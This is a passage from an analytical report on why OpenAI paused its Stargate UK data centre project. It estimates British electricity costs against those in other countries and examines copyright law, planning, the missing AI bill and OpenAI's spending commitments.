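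If the 5,000 jobs include the 4,300 for Cambois, about 700 remain for everything else in the zone, including any expansion at Cobalt Park. The government has never given a separate figure for jobs at Stargate UK. The combined authority did not assign any of the £30 billion to the project either, and its release describes the project separately, after the investment and job totals.

EuropeanPowell goes further and argues that the designation brought no new development, because the ten Cambois data centres already had planning permission and no more were planned. This is mostly right about Cambois, although a developer has since applied to build another data centre nearby, at West Sleekburn. But the argument leaves out Cobalt Park, where the designation came with a new proposal, Stargate UK.

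The pause therefore removed no identifiable money or jobs from the official totals, and the authorities have kept those totals. In May 2026, a month after OpenAI's statement, the North East Combined Authority still advertised "more than 5,000 new jobs and up to £30 billion" in a prospectus. It wrote there that private partners "are planning to invest £30 billion" over the next decade, although it also put the committed amount at £10 billion. The prospectus described Cobalt Park as "already operational", with plans for major expansion, and its infrastructure pages named neither OpenAI nor Nscale. The government's own initial contribution to AI skills, adoption and innovation in the region was £5 million. In early December the authority was still promising over 5,000 jobs on its web page *AI Growth Zone*.

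## What electricity would have cost

Electricity for the first 8,000 chips of Stargate UK would probably have cost between £9 million and £24 million a year more in Britain than in the United States. The range is wide because large British users pay very different prices for electricity and OpenAI has never said what price it expected. Even £24 million is small compared with the yearly cost of the chips and buildings, about £147 million based on figures Nvidia published in September 2025.

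### What large users pay in Britain

Britain had the highest industrial electricity price in 2024 among the 25 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) that reported one, according to the September 2025 edition of the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2025). The IEA's members are mostly rich countries. The median price was 15.79p per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or about £158 per MWh. British industry pays about 60 per cent more than the median, according to the energy publisher PE Media Network, which implies a price of about £253 per MWh.

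That is an average for industrial customers. British businesses negotiate their own contracts, and the biggest usually get much better terms. Nesta, a British research foundation, found that extra-large manufacturers paid around 12p per kWh (£120 per MWh) in 2025, while small ones paid more than twice as much. The government classes a manufacturer as extra-large if it uses more than 150,000 MWh a year. The first stage of Stargate UK would only just have passed that threshold, using about 152,000 MWh if it ran at full power all year.

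But a data centre would probably have paid more than £120. About 500 of Britain's most energy-intensive businesses receive relief worth £30 to £40 per MWh on average, which lowers the figure for the largest manufacturers. The official manufacturing prices also exclude the climate change levy, a tax on business energy use.

Other official tables, which compare Britain with the European Union, give a much higher price. *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025*, by the blogger Turver, uses them to give a figure of 22.39p per kWh, or £224 per MWh, for very large users. Turver's *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest in Europe* gives a similar figure, 22.32p, for a different period. Turver is campaigning against British energy policy, but the prices come from the government.

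The plausible range of electricity prices for Stargate UK is therefore about £120 to £224 per MWh. The June 2026 edition of the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* gives an average for all manufacturers of £175 in the first quarter of 2026, near the middle of that range. That average is a reasonable central estimate for a large site without special relief.

### Prices abroad

Neither the United States nor Norway gave the IEA an industrial price for 2024. For 2023, Britain's statistics office, the ONS, put British prices at four times those in the United States and Canada. If that ratio still held in 2024, American industry paid about £63 per MWh. This figure is also an average for industrial users, and the largest American users may well have paid less.

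The best available figure for Norway is a wholesale price, which excludes delivery and tax. According to the forecasting company AleaSoft, wholesale prices in the third quarter of 2025, when the partners announced Stargate UK, averaged €36.01 per MWh in the Nordic market, €49.21 in France and €83.78 in Britain. At 87p to the euro, these are about £31, £43 and £73. With delivery added, a data centre in Norway would have paid more than £31 per MWh, but still far less than in Britain.

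In its report on the pause, The Next Web wrote that British industrial electricity prices were more than four times those in the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The American comparison is about right for 2023. The Finnish comparison, if anything, understates the gap for very large users, who paid £44 per MWh in Finland on Turver's figures, about a fifth of the British price. But the IEA has no Norwegian price for 2024, and the British wholesale price was only a little over twice the Nordic one.

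How British electricity prices compare with those in France and Germany depends heavily on who qualifies for relief, so a data centre would not automatically have found cheap power by moving to Germany. According to British government analysis cited by Nesta, a heavily supported industrial firm would pay £86 per MWh in Britain from 2026, £69 in France and £60 in Germany. German businesses with less support pay much more. The Brussels Times' *EU's non-household electricity costs drop 3.5%, yet rates surge in some nations* gives a German price equivalent to about £197 per MWh for businesses using 500 to 2,000 MWh a year in the second half of 2025.

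| Country | Kind of price | £ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Extra-large manufacturers, 2025 | 120 |
| Britain | All manufacturers, first quarter of 2026 | 175 |
| Britain | Very large users, European comparison | 224 |
| Britain | Heavily supported industry, from 2026 | 86 |
| France | Heavily supported industry, from 2026 | 69 |
| Germany | Heavily supported industry, from 2026 | 60 |
| Finland | Very large users, European comparison | 44 |
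| United States | Average industrial user, estimated | 63 |
| Norway | Nordic wholesale price only, third quarter of 2025 | 31 |

### What makes up the British price

In Britain's wholesale electricity market, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand in each period sets the price paid to all generators. That station usually burns gas. In 2021 gas stations produced 43 per cent of British electricity but set the price 97 per cent of the time, according to Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity*. In France, which has many nuclear plants, gas set the price only 7 per cent of the time. A British wind farm can therefore earn a price based on the cost of gas even though it has no fuel costs, and when gas becomes more expensive, so does most of the electricity on the market.

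Gas accounts for only part of the difference between Britain and its neighbours. In the third quarter of 2025, manufacturers paid an average of 16.5p per kWh for electricity, or £165 per MWh, according to the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (December 2025). The wholesale price in that quarter was about £73, 44 per cent of the total. Most of the other £92 went on networks, policy levies and suppliers' costs.

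Italy's wholesale price was higher than Britain's in that quarter, at €110.35 per MWh. But in the second half of 2025, medium-sized businesses paid more in Britain than in Italy or any of the 13 other EU countries in the government's comparison. Charges added after the wholesale stage evidently have a large effect on what businesses pay.

Network charges pay for the high-voltage transmission system, the local lines that carry power to customers and the work of balancing supply and demand. Policy levies mainly pay for earlier support for renewable generators. Deloitte estimates that two renewable energy schemes and the climate change levy together make up about 10 per cent of industrial bills. Other countries pay for some of these policies through general taxation.

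Britain also gives large industrial users smaller discounts than France or Germany does. Nesta found that between 2008 and 2023, household electricity prices averaged 2.8 times those for very large industrial users in Germany, 2.5 times in France and 1.6 times in Britain. German households and smaller businesses help pay for cheap industrial power, so Britain could copy the German price only by moving costs onto other customers or taxpayers.

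### How the war on Iran changed the price

A month before the war, traders expected European electricity prices to stay roughly level. On 26 January 2026, contracts for EU power in 2026 averaged around $95 per MWh, in line with 2025, and those for 2027 were about $85, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. The resulting crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, drove up the price of liquefied natural gas, which countries import by ship. Wholesale electricity prices rose in several regions from March. In the second quarter of 2026, EU prices were more than 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the United States was much less affected, according to an IEA report quoted in Climate Control News' *Local energy prices plummet*. The war therefore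 widened the gap between European and American electricity prices.

If British wholesale prices also rose by 30 per cent from their third-quarter 2025 level, they went up by about £22 per MWh. The rise could have been larger, because gas often sets the British price.

Official prices for the first quarter barely reflect this because they include only about a month of war and many businesses had already fixed their prices by contract. The average price across all British businesses was 6.2 per cent lower than a year earlier. *Electricity prices*, by the price-tracking site GlobalPetrolPrices, also found that the war had had a relatively small effect on retail prices by then. Crude oil rose much more, costing 78 per cent more in May than a year before, but this mainly affected road fuel.

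Network charges were rising at about the same time because Ofgem, the energy regulator, had allowed network companies to collect more money to upgrade the grid. ScottishPower's *Energy prices by meter type for London* lists an increase of 0.70p per kWh, or £7 per MWh, in the transmission charge from 1 April 2026, eight days before OpenAI's statement. A large site near Newcastle would have faced a different charge, so this is only a rough guide. A levy that funds relief for heavy industry also rose by 50 per cent in April, according to Smarter Business' *UK Energy Market Report* (2026), but on Nesta's figures this added no more than about £1 per MWh.

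Later changes to Ofgem's cap on household bills suggest the pressure did not pass quickly. The cap for April to June 2026 still included lower wholesale costs, according to *Energy Price Cap*, a summary on the meter operators' website. Ofgem then raised the cap by 13 per cent for July to September. In November it announced a 26 per cent increase from January 2027, which it linked to wholesale gas prices, the continuing conflict and higher winter energy use, according to Enerdata's *Ofgem plans to increase UK energy price cap by 26% starting 2027* (2026). Data centres have no such cap, but their suppliers buy in the same wholesale market.

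### A worked example

Stargate UK's power use can be estimated from Nscale's plan for Loughton, where Nscale intended to put 23,040 GPUs in a data centre with 50 MW of capacity. That is about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, slightly less than the Norwegian project implies. On that ratio, and running at full power all year:

- 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 MW and use 152,000 MWh a year;
- 31,000 GPUs would need about 67 MW and use 589,000 MWh a year.

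At the central British price of £175 per MWh, electricity for 8,000 GPUs would cost about £27 million a year. It would cost £18 million at the lowest British price and £34 million at the highest. The same electricity would cost roughly £10 million in the United States, £7 million in Finland and at least £5 million in Norway. At the prices available to supported industry, it would cost £10 million in France and £9 million in Germany. Electricity for 31,000 GPUs would cost £71 million to £132 million a year in Britain and about £37 million in the United States.

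Two of the assumptions may be inaccurate, because data centres do not run at full power all the time and the 50 MW at Loughton may not include all the power needed for cooling.

In November 2025 the government said that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year from a discount of up to £24 per MWh. At the full discount, that saving implies a more realistic average load of about 76 per cent of full power. The Adam Smith Institute's *Electricity Tracker* uses only 15 per cent in a similar example, which seems much too low for a building full of chips that cost tens of thousands of pounds each.

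An upper estimate for cooling comes from *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), in which HM Treasury asks new data centres to use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit that reaches the computers. If the 50 MW covers only the computers, a site that just met this standard would use 30 per cent more electricity than that.

The table shows how much more Stargate UK would have paid for electricity each year at British prices than at the estimated American price of £63 per MWh.

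| Case | MWh a year | British price £120 | British price £175 | British price £224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 GPUs, full power | 152,000 | £9m | £17m | £24m |
| 8,000 GPUs, 76 per cent load | 116,000 | £7m | £13m | £19m |
| 8,000 GPUs, full power, 30 per cent extra for cooling | 198,000 | £11m | £22m | £32m |
| 31,000 GPUs, full power | 589,000 | £34m | £66m | £95m |

Using the lowest British price probably understates the gap between British and American prices, because it compares a price for the largest British manufacturers with an average for all American industry.

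Neither OpenAI nor Nscale published the cost of the chips and buildings. Nvidia's British investment figures work out at about £92,000 per GPU, or £730 million for 8,000. Spreading that cost evenly over five years gives about £147 million a year. A four-year life would raise it to £183 million. Buildings last longer than chips, which would reduce the yearly figure, but interest on borrowed money would increase it.

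On the central estimate, the extra £17 million for British electricity equals about 12 per cent of the yearly cost of the equipment. Equipment and electricity together would cost £174 million a year in Britain, about 11 per cent more than the £157 million in the United States. Across the range of British electricity prices, the difference is 6 to 16 per cent. The percentages are the same for 31,000 GPUs, because every cost in this simple model is proportional to the number of chips.

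### How the bill would have reached OpenAI

OpenAI would not necessarily have bought any electricity itself. At Cobalt Park, a data hall owner such as Stellium might have bought power from a supplier and charged Nscale for it. Nscale would then have charged OpenAI for the use of the chips.

A data centre landlord can measure a tenant's electricity use and pass on the cost, along with a share of the power used for cooling. The tenant then pays more whenever the landlord's electricity price rises. A company that rents out computing capacity can instead charge a single hourly price per GPU that includes electricity. If the company fixes that price for several years, it takes the risk that electricity will become more expensive, and normally charges more in return. The contract can also let the price rise with energy costs, which leaves the customer with the risk.

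OpenAI and Nscale have not published any proposed terms. A price per GPU-hour seems more likely, since OpenAI was considering taking GPUs rather than renting a building. In the worked example, the equipment costs about £2.09 per GPU-hour over five years. Electricity adds 26p to 49p in Britain, compared with about 14p in the United States. Nscale would also have needed to cover staff, maintenance, interest and profit, so electricity would have been a smaller share of the actual price than it is in this example.

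### The discount for AI Growth Zones

Two months after the Stargate UK announcement, the government promised to cut electricity costs for data centres in some AI growth zones. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) sets out discounts of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, starting in April 2027, subject to legislation. The government would review the scheme in 2030.

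The discount is meant to reflect a saving elsewhere in the electricity system. On windy days, Scottish wind farms can produce more power than the grid can carry south. The system operator then pays some of them to stop and pays power stations closer to the customers to generate instead. A data centre in the north can use some of the power that would otherwise be wasted. The department proposed to pass the savings on to data centres by exempting them from part of the charges they pay into the electricity system, and said this would not cost other customers anything.

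Cobalt Park met the geographical test because it is in the North East growth zone, but Stargate UK might not have received the full £14. The department quotes its maximum discounts for a 500 MW data centre, about 30 times the size of the project's first stage, although it sets no minimum size. It also limits the scheme to "eligible" projects without fully defining them. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), by the law firm CMS, explains that the discount is supposed to match the savings up to a cap for each area, so £14 is a ceiling. *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027*, by the electricity supplier Drax, adds that the method for allocating the discount was still under consultation.

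At the full rate, the discount would have been worth about £2.1 million a year for 8,000 GPUs, or 3p per GPU-hour, and about £8.2 million a year for 31,000. It would have closed about an eighth of the gap with the United States at the central British price. The discount would have started more than a year after OpenAI was due to take the first chips, and OpenAI could have counted on it for only about three years before the review.

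The discount was apparently still a plan in early December 2026. In a press release on 6 December, the Scottish Greens criticised the government for "proposing" it when household bills were about to rise (*Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres*, 2026). They estimated the yearly electricity bill of a 500 MW data centre at about £900 million, or roughly £205 per MWh at full power, which is within the range used here.

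Another government scheme, the British Industry Supercharger, would have saved Stargate UK more, but the project probably would not have qualified. The scheme takes an average of £30 to £40 per MWh off the costs of about 500 energy-intensive businesses. Among other tests, a business's electricity costs must exceed 20 per cent of its gross value added, which is broadly its wages, profits and depreciation. At the central price, Stargate UK's electricity bill would have equalled only 18 per cent of the yearly cost of its equipment, before counting any wages or profits, so it would probably have failed this test.

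The government was also preparing the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme, which would cut electricity costs by up to £40 per MWh for about 7,000 firms in priority industries. It would exempt them from the cost of two renewable energy schemes and of payments that keep spare generating capacity available. This would have saved the first stage of Stargate UK up to £6 million a year, nearly three times as much as the growth zone discount. But the scheme needed legislation too, and OpenAI could not have assumed that data centres would qualify.

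Ministers' public emphasis had shifted by October 2026. HM Treasury wrote in its covenant that data centres should pay any energy costs they create, so that households and other businesses "do not pick up the bill". A discount that only returned genuine savings would be consistent with this, but any larger subsidy would be much harder to defend.

### Did energy cause the pause?

British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI joined Stargate UK in September 2025. Official figures had shown that Britain had the highest prices in the IEA table for 2023, and OpenAI, which was looking for data centres in several countries, must have known that power was cheaper in Norway and Texas. If high prices alone had ruled out a British project, OpenAI could have declined to take part then.

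The most widely used official measure of electricity prices had changed little by spring 2026. The average price for manufacturers rose from £165 per MWh in the third quarter of 2025 to £175 in the first quarter of 2026, but the rise looks seasonal, since the price was £184 in the first quarter of 2025. The government had meanwhile promised a discount that did not exist when OpenAI made its announcement. Kanishka Narayan's statement in April that there had been "no change to energy pricing" fairly describes these averages, but not wholesale prices after the war began or network charges from 1 April.

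The war and the new network charges are therefore the most likely explanations for what had changed. On the rough estimates above, they might together have added £29 per MWh to the British price, or about £4.4 million a year for 8,000 GPUs. That is 2 to 3 per cent of the combined cost of equipment and electricity. A company firmly committed to a project of this size would not normally abandon it because of that increase alone.

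The timing also makes the war less likely to be the main cause. OpenAI was supposed to start using the chips by 31 March 2026. To meet that date, Nscale would have had to secure chips, find a data hall and agree terms with OpenAI well before the fighting started at the end of February. There is no public sign that it had done so, and higher gas prices in March would not explain a lack of preparation between September and February.

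PE Media Network wrote in April that energy costs were "undoubtedly a factor" and suggested that OpenAI might also have wanted concessions on regulation. Its evidence was that British energy prices are high, which shows that the complaint was reasonable but not that energy costs were the deciding factor in the pause. It also wrongly described Stargate UK as partly a chip manufacturing project.

OpenAI has a better defence than the averages suggest. Nvidia chips cost much the same everywhere, so their price has little influence on the choice between two countries. Electricity is probably the largest cost that varies. A company choosing between two otherwise identical sites would have good reason to reject the one that costs 11 per cent more to run, even if electricity is a small part of the total.

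OpenAI could also say that its statement was about "long-term infrastructure investment". A contract lasting five years or more depends on future prices, and by April 2026 these were much harder to predict in Britain than in the United States. At the project's full size, the extra cost would have been £34 million to £95 million a year. The promised discount was small, had not become law and might have ended after 2030. OpenAI may not have seen a detailed price until after September.

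This defence would be convincing only for a data centre that could go anywhere. OpenAI had proposed Stargate UK for sovereign compute customers, whom a cheaper site in Texas could not have served. For that business, OpenAI needed to know whether British hospitals, banks and government departments would pay enough to cover an extra 12p to 35p per GPU-hour. It has published nothing about their demand or the prices it would have charged them.

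Other developers accepted the same electricity market, including QTS at Cambois, in the same growth zone. In its paper on the zones, the government identifies slow grid connections, not prices, as the "single biggest blocker" to building them. Energy costs gave OpenAI good reason to be cautious about 31,000 GPUs, and the war strengthened that reason. Those costs are a weaker explanation for its failure to take even the first 8,000, and they explain why the project did not restart after April better than they explain the lack of preparation before then.

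## Copyright and the other rules OpenAI may have meant

OpenAI named copyright as a concern only in its remark to Politico, not in the statement it emailed to Bloomberg. According to Knobloch, Politico connected the remark to a decision on AI and copyright that British ministers had taken three weeks earlier. Other outlets then reported copyright as one of the main obstacles. Reporters made the copyright explanation more prominent and more specific than OpenAI had.

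OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) is a better guide to its thinking. It contains the company's answers to a government consultation in February 2025, almost seven months before the company announced Stargate UK. Asked how ministers could encourage companies to train models in Britain, OpenAI replied that the country's "legal framework, its planning approach to datacenters, and its energy costs" had to be competitive. OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons in April 2026, but left out planning. It clearly did not invent these complaints to explain the pause, but it already had them when it announced Stargate UK.

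### The dispute over training

Training a large model involves copying huge numbers of texts, images or recordings, many of them under copyright. British law allows copying without the owner's permission for data mining (using software to find patterns in large collections), but only for non-commercial research. A company that downloads copyrighted works in Britain to train a commercial model therefore normally needs permission. In the United States, AI companies rely on fair use, a principle under which courts excuse some unlicensed copying case by case.

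In December 2024 the British government consulted on four options:

- leaving the law as it was;
- strengthening copyright, so that AI companies would need a licence in all cases;
- a broad exception for data mining, which owners could not refuse;
- an exception that owners could opt out of, with AI companies disclosing more about their training data.

Ministers preferred the opt-out exception. Many people in the creative industries objected that it would let AI companies use their work to compete with them without paying for it, and that opting out would be impractical. Computer Weekly reported that Elton John and Dua Lipa fronted the campaign against it. Only 3 per cent of respondents backed the government's proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. That figure is a poor measure of public opinion because many of the 11,520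 responses repeated or built on template letters.

The argument spread to a data bill then going through Parliament, which the Commons and Lords sent back and forth. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they settled on a compromise that required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

The UK Government met the deadline with its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which it dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option without choosing a replacement. It promised not to reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would help the economy and protect creators. Computer Weekly described this as a holding position that "barred open access to copyrighted works for AI training", but the report changed no law, so unlicensed commercial training in Britain remained as risky as before.

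Ministers had decided little more by the autumn. The government was still promising to look at best practice on disclosing training data when it replied to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* in August 2026. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, complained in a letter to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, that it was unclear which minister was in charge of the subject after a reorganisation of departments (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

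Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in the cabinet, described the law in much stronger terms at the Labour Party conference. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan said it was "currently illegal" to develop a frontier (most advanced) large language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the position. Companies may train on material they own or have licensed, and those that use other material risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. Narayan was arguing that Britain did not need a new law against superintelligence, and because he presented the copyright rules as a safeguard, he is unlikely to be in a hurry to relax them.

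### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI wanted the broad exception and accepted three conditions on it: developers should obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works. It argued that companies make long-term investments where the law clearly supports them, and that fair use had made its Stargate investment in the United States possible.

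OpenAI also argued against the opt-out exception, because it expected so many owners to opt out that the result would be "similar in practice" to the existing law, with extra compliance costs. The March 2026 decision is therefore an odd reason for the pause, since ministers had withdrawn a proposal that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI did lose the prospect of an early change in its favour, but that prospect was already slim when it announced Stargate UK, because the government had never preferred the broad exception.

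### Running a foreign-trained model in Britain

Stargate UK was meant to run models "on local computing power in the UK", according to the launch text that TechRound quotes. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally applies to it. OpenAI relied on this principle in its submission when it objected to extending British copyright to training that was lawful elsewhere. Even on Narayan's exaggerated account of the law, OpenAI could have run a foreign-trained model at Cobalt Park.

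Running a model in Britain still carries some copyright risk. The table is based on the UK Government's account of the law.

| Activity in Britain | Position under copyright law |
|---|---|
| Importing or possessing a model trained abroad | Can be unlawful if the model is an "infringing copy" and the company knows this or has reason to believe it |
| Training the model further on new material | Copies need a licence unless an exception applies |
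| Downloading outside documents to answer a question | Copies need a licence unless an exception applies |
| Producing an answer that reproduces a substantial part of a protected work | Can be unlawful, and both the user and the provider may be liable |

The first of these activities was at issue in Getty Images v Stability AI, the first British court decision on copyright and AI training. Getty, which licenses photographs, originally claimed that Stability AI had copied its pictures in Britain to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it abandoned that claim and another about the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

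That left secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May says is aimed at "downstream dealings with copyright-infringing goods". A company can be liable for importing or dealing in an infringing copy that somebody else made. A copy made abroad can count as infringing if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025. The law applies to an "article", which the judge accepted can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). A model trained abroad could therefore be an infringing copy in principle, but only if it contained or reproduced a protected work. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did, so Getty lost on this point.

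The judgment came seven weeks after the Stargate UK announcement and favoured AI companies, so the law on running foreign-trained models in Britain had become slightly better for OpenAI in the months before the pause. But it was not settled. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, according to Tobitt (2025). Stability AI did not get permission to appeal against limited findings of trade mark infringement, as Popple and Acton (2026) report.

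Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A key question, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. If it doesn't have to, a company could infringe copyright by training a model abroad in a way that British law forbids and then bringing it into Britain. That could affect most leading models. The appeal cannot settle whether unlicensed training in Britain is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

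OpenAI might be liable even under the High Court's test. In a case brought by GEMA, which represents songwriters and composers, a Munich court treated song lyrics in an OpenAI model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. British judges do not have to follow that decision, but a claimant could use similar evidence to argue that a model contains copies.

The Next Web argued in April that a British data centre "creates legal jurisdiction" and could expose OpenAI to costs it does not face in America. The argument was the reporter's own, and he or she linked it to the rules on training data. The law on secondary infringement, which covers imports, supports it better. OpenAI arguably imports no model when it answers British users from machines in Texas, but it would import one if it loaded the model onto chips near Newcastle.

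### Whether uncertainty would deter a long investment

Some respondents to the consultation wanted British copyright law to cover models trained overseas. The government neither accepted nor rejected this, and said it would keep watching foreign developments and court rulings. A contract for 31,000 GPUs would last for years, and if Parliament imposed such a rule in that time, OpenAI might be paying for machines on which it could not run its best models without legal risk.

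The existing law also limited how OpenAI could use the chips. If British demand had been weak, OpenAI might have wanted to use the spare chips for training, but training on unlicensed material in Britain would have risked a lawsuit. The think tank Onward argues that the lack of a copyright exception for commercial training leads developers, including British ones, to train abroad, which reduces investment in Britain.

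There is little official evidence of a link between copyright and investment. In its impact assessment, the UK Government called the economic effect of the current rules uncertain and "potentially limiting growth". In its main report, it was also unsure whether reform would attract much investment in AI development.

OpenAI's behaviour in America also weakens the argument. Fair use is unsettled there, with more than 70 copyright cases reportedly brought against AI developers, yet OpenAI has made the country the centre of its building programme. Evidently it can invest despite legal uncertainty when it has a good legal argument and other reasons to build. British law on commercial training is clearer than American law but favours copyright owners, so settling the rules quickly would have helped OpenAI only if ministers had settled them in its favour.

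OpenAI also knew in September 2025 that copyright reform was unresolved and that the government had to report by the following March. It may have waited for the report and lost patience when ministers did not choose an option. The pause came 22 days after the report, which is consistent with that explanation. But if OpenAI was waiting for the decision, it is unlikely to have planned to start taking chips in the same quarter, unless it thought that running models did not depend on the outcome.

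OpenAI's plans for its London office support the same conclusion. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that less competitive UK regulation would make it harder to expand its research in Britain. Yet in April 2026 RTÉ reported that OpenAI planned to make London its largest research hub outside the United States.

Amanda Brock, chief executive of the technology body OpenUK, told Computing that copyright might be the real reason for the pause or "a convenient excuse", but she was sure that years of indecision had hurt both technology companies and creators. Bill McCluggage, the former government IT official, suggested to Computer Weekly that OpenAI may have been using the pause to press for clearer policy and more support. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would explain why OpenAI brought up a dispute about training models when the project was for running them.

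Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, told Computer Weekly it was "laughable" to cite regulation as a reason for the pause, given the rules and "similar copyright issues" elsewhere in Europe. He thought energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched global plans were more likely reasons.

Clement-Jones's comparison is weak for training models. On paper, EU law is more permissive than Britain's because it has a general data mining exception with an opt-out, although OpenAI complained in 2025 that uncertainty about the opt-out was restricting investment. The comparison is much stronger for a data centre that runs finished models, where Britain does not look harsher than the EU. The EU has transparency rules for AI developers that Britain lacks, and the Munich ruling went against OpenAI. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that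 Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative, blamed the government's indecision, saying ministers had left "everyone in limbo, with a sub-optimal non-solution for all concerned" by "ducking" the copyright question in March. This fairly describes the position of companies that want to train AI models in Britain and creators who want to sell licences. It applies less well to Stargate UK, whose main legal risk was the Getty appeal, which ministers could not decide.

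### Planning consent

Of the other possible meanings of "regulation", planning has the best support in OpenAI's own words, because the company named it in the 2025 submission. Developers also commonly complained about it. In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology treated planning consent as one of the main barriers to AI data centres. It proposed £4.5 million for a team of planning experts to help councils, and new national policy that would give weight to projects in AI Growth Zones. It was also working to let data centres use the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, and would explore cutting that system's decision times from 18 months to 12.

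Planning rules cannot have blocked Stargate UK directly, since nobody had applied for permission for it at Cobalt Park. OpenAI might have expected delays for the full 31,000 GPUs, but policy was moving in its favour between the announcement and the pause.

OpenAI may also have meant the rules for connecting to the grid. The Next Web reported that requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts by June 2025, with data centres accounting for about 75 gigawatts. New connections take three to eight years. That wait is a serious obstacle for a developer starting on an undeveloped site, but Cobalt Park already had a large power supply.

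### The missing AI bill

DIGIT linked the pause to Britain's "still-forming AI regulatory framework". Britain has no general law on AI. Holmes wanted one that would cover every sector, and argued that clear and consistent rules would help data centre builders as well as start-ups. In April Holmes expected the government to leave such a bill out of the King's Speech on 13 May, which would set out its plans for legislation. In the autumn Narayan was still refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

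There is no sign that OpenAI paused because it wanted a bill. In 2025 it asked ministers not to go beyond EU transparency requirements and to avoid separate British standards for labelling AI content, which suggests it worried more about new duties than about the lack of them. Still, without a law, future duties are unknown, and a cautious investor might count that as a risk. That risk grew in September 2026, when pressure for legislation on frontier AI increased after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and reports of cyberattacks by AI agents. This might help explain why OpenAI had not restarted the project by December, but it came too late to explain the pause.

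### Online safety duties

The case that OpenAI meant online safety rules is the weakest. OpenAI did not mention them in its emailed statement or in its reported remark about copyright. Their only visible connection with Stargate UK is that American officials objected to them in the wider trade talks. The Online Safety Act also applies to services with enough users in Britain, wherever their servers are, so pausing a British data centre would not remove any duties OpenAI already has under the Act for ChatGPT.

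## OpenAI's spending plans and the demand for British capacity

Stargate UK was one of four projects on which OpenAI changed course within six weeks in spring 2026. Two of the others were data centres in Texas and Norway, where electricity is much cheaper than in Britain and British rules do not apply. But OpenAI was not cutting its spending overall. By the end of April it had signed American contracts for about 150 times the computing capacity that the whole British plan would have needed.

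### Revenue, losses and computing commitments

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a growing company's actual revenue for that year is lower.

OpenAI was also making large losses. In the second quarter of 2026, which began eight days before the pause, it had revenue of $6.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It was therefore spending about $2.50 for every dollar it earned. OpenAI's net loss rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $39 billion in 2025, according to *Творець ChatGPT вийде на біржу зі збитком у 39 мільярдів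 доларів*, a report by the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. The site attributes the increase to a change in the company's valuation, which is an accounting entry and uses no cash, so the net loss is misleading and the operating results are a better guide.

OpenAI had said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on AI infrastructure in the coming years. By 20 February 2026, seven weeks before it paused Stargate UK, it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, Fortune reported, and forecasting about $280 billion in revenue for that year. The second spending figure is less than half the first, but the two may cover different periods, because the $1.4 trillion had no stated end date.

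One of OpenAI's largest sources of money had also become doubtful. In September 2025, the month of the Stargate UK announcement, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By the end of January 2026 the talks had broken down after some people at Nvidia raised concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Four months after it was signed, the letter, like the British announcement, was still a statement of intent rather than a contract.

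In late March, OpenAI was adding $10 billion to a funding round that would total more than $120 billion, according to *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge. With that much money, OpenAI could afford 8,000 chips in Britain.

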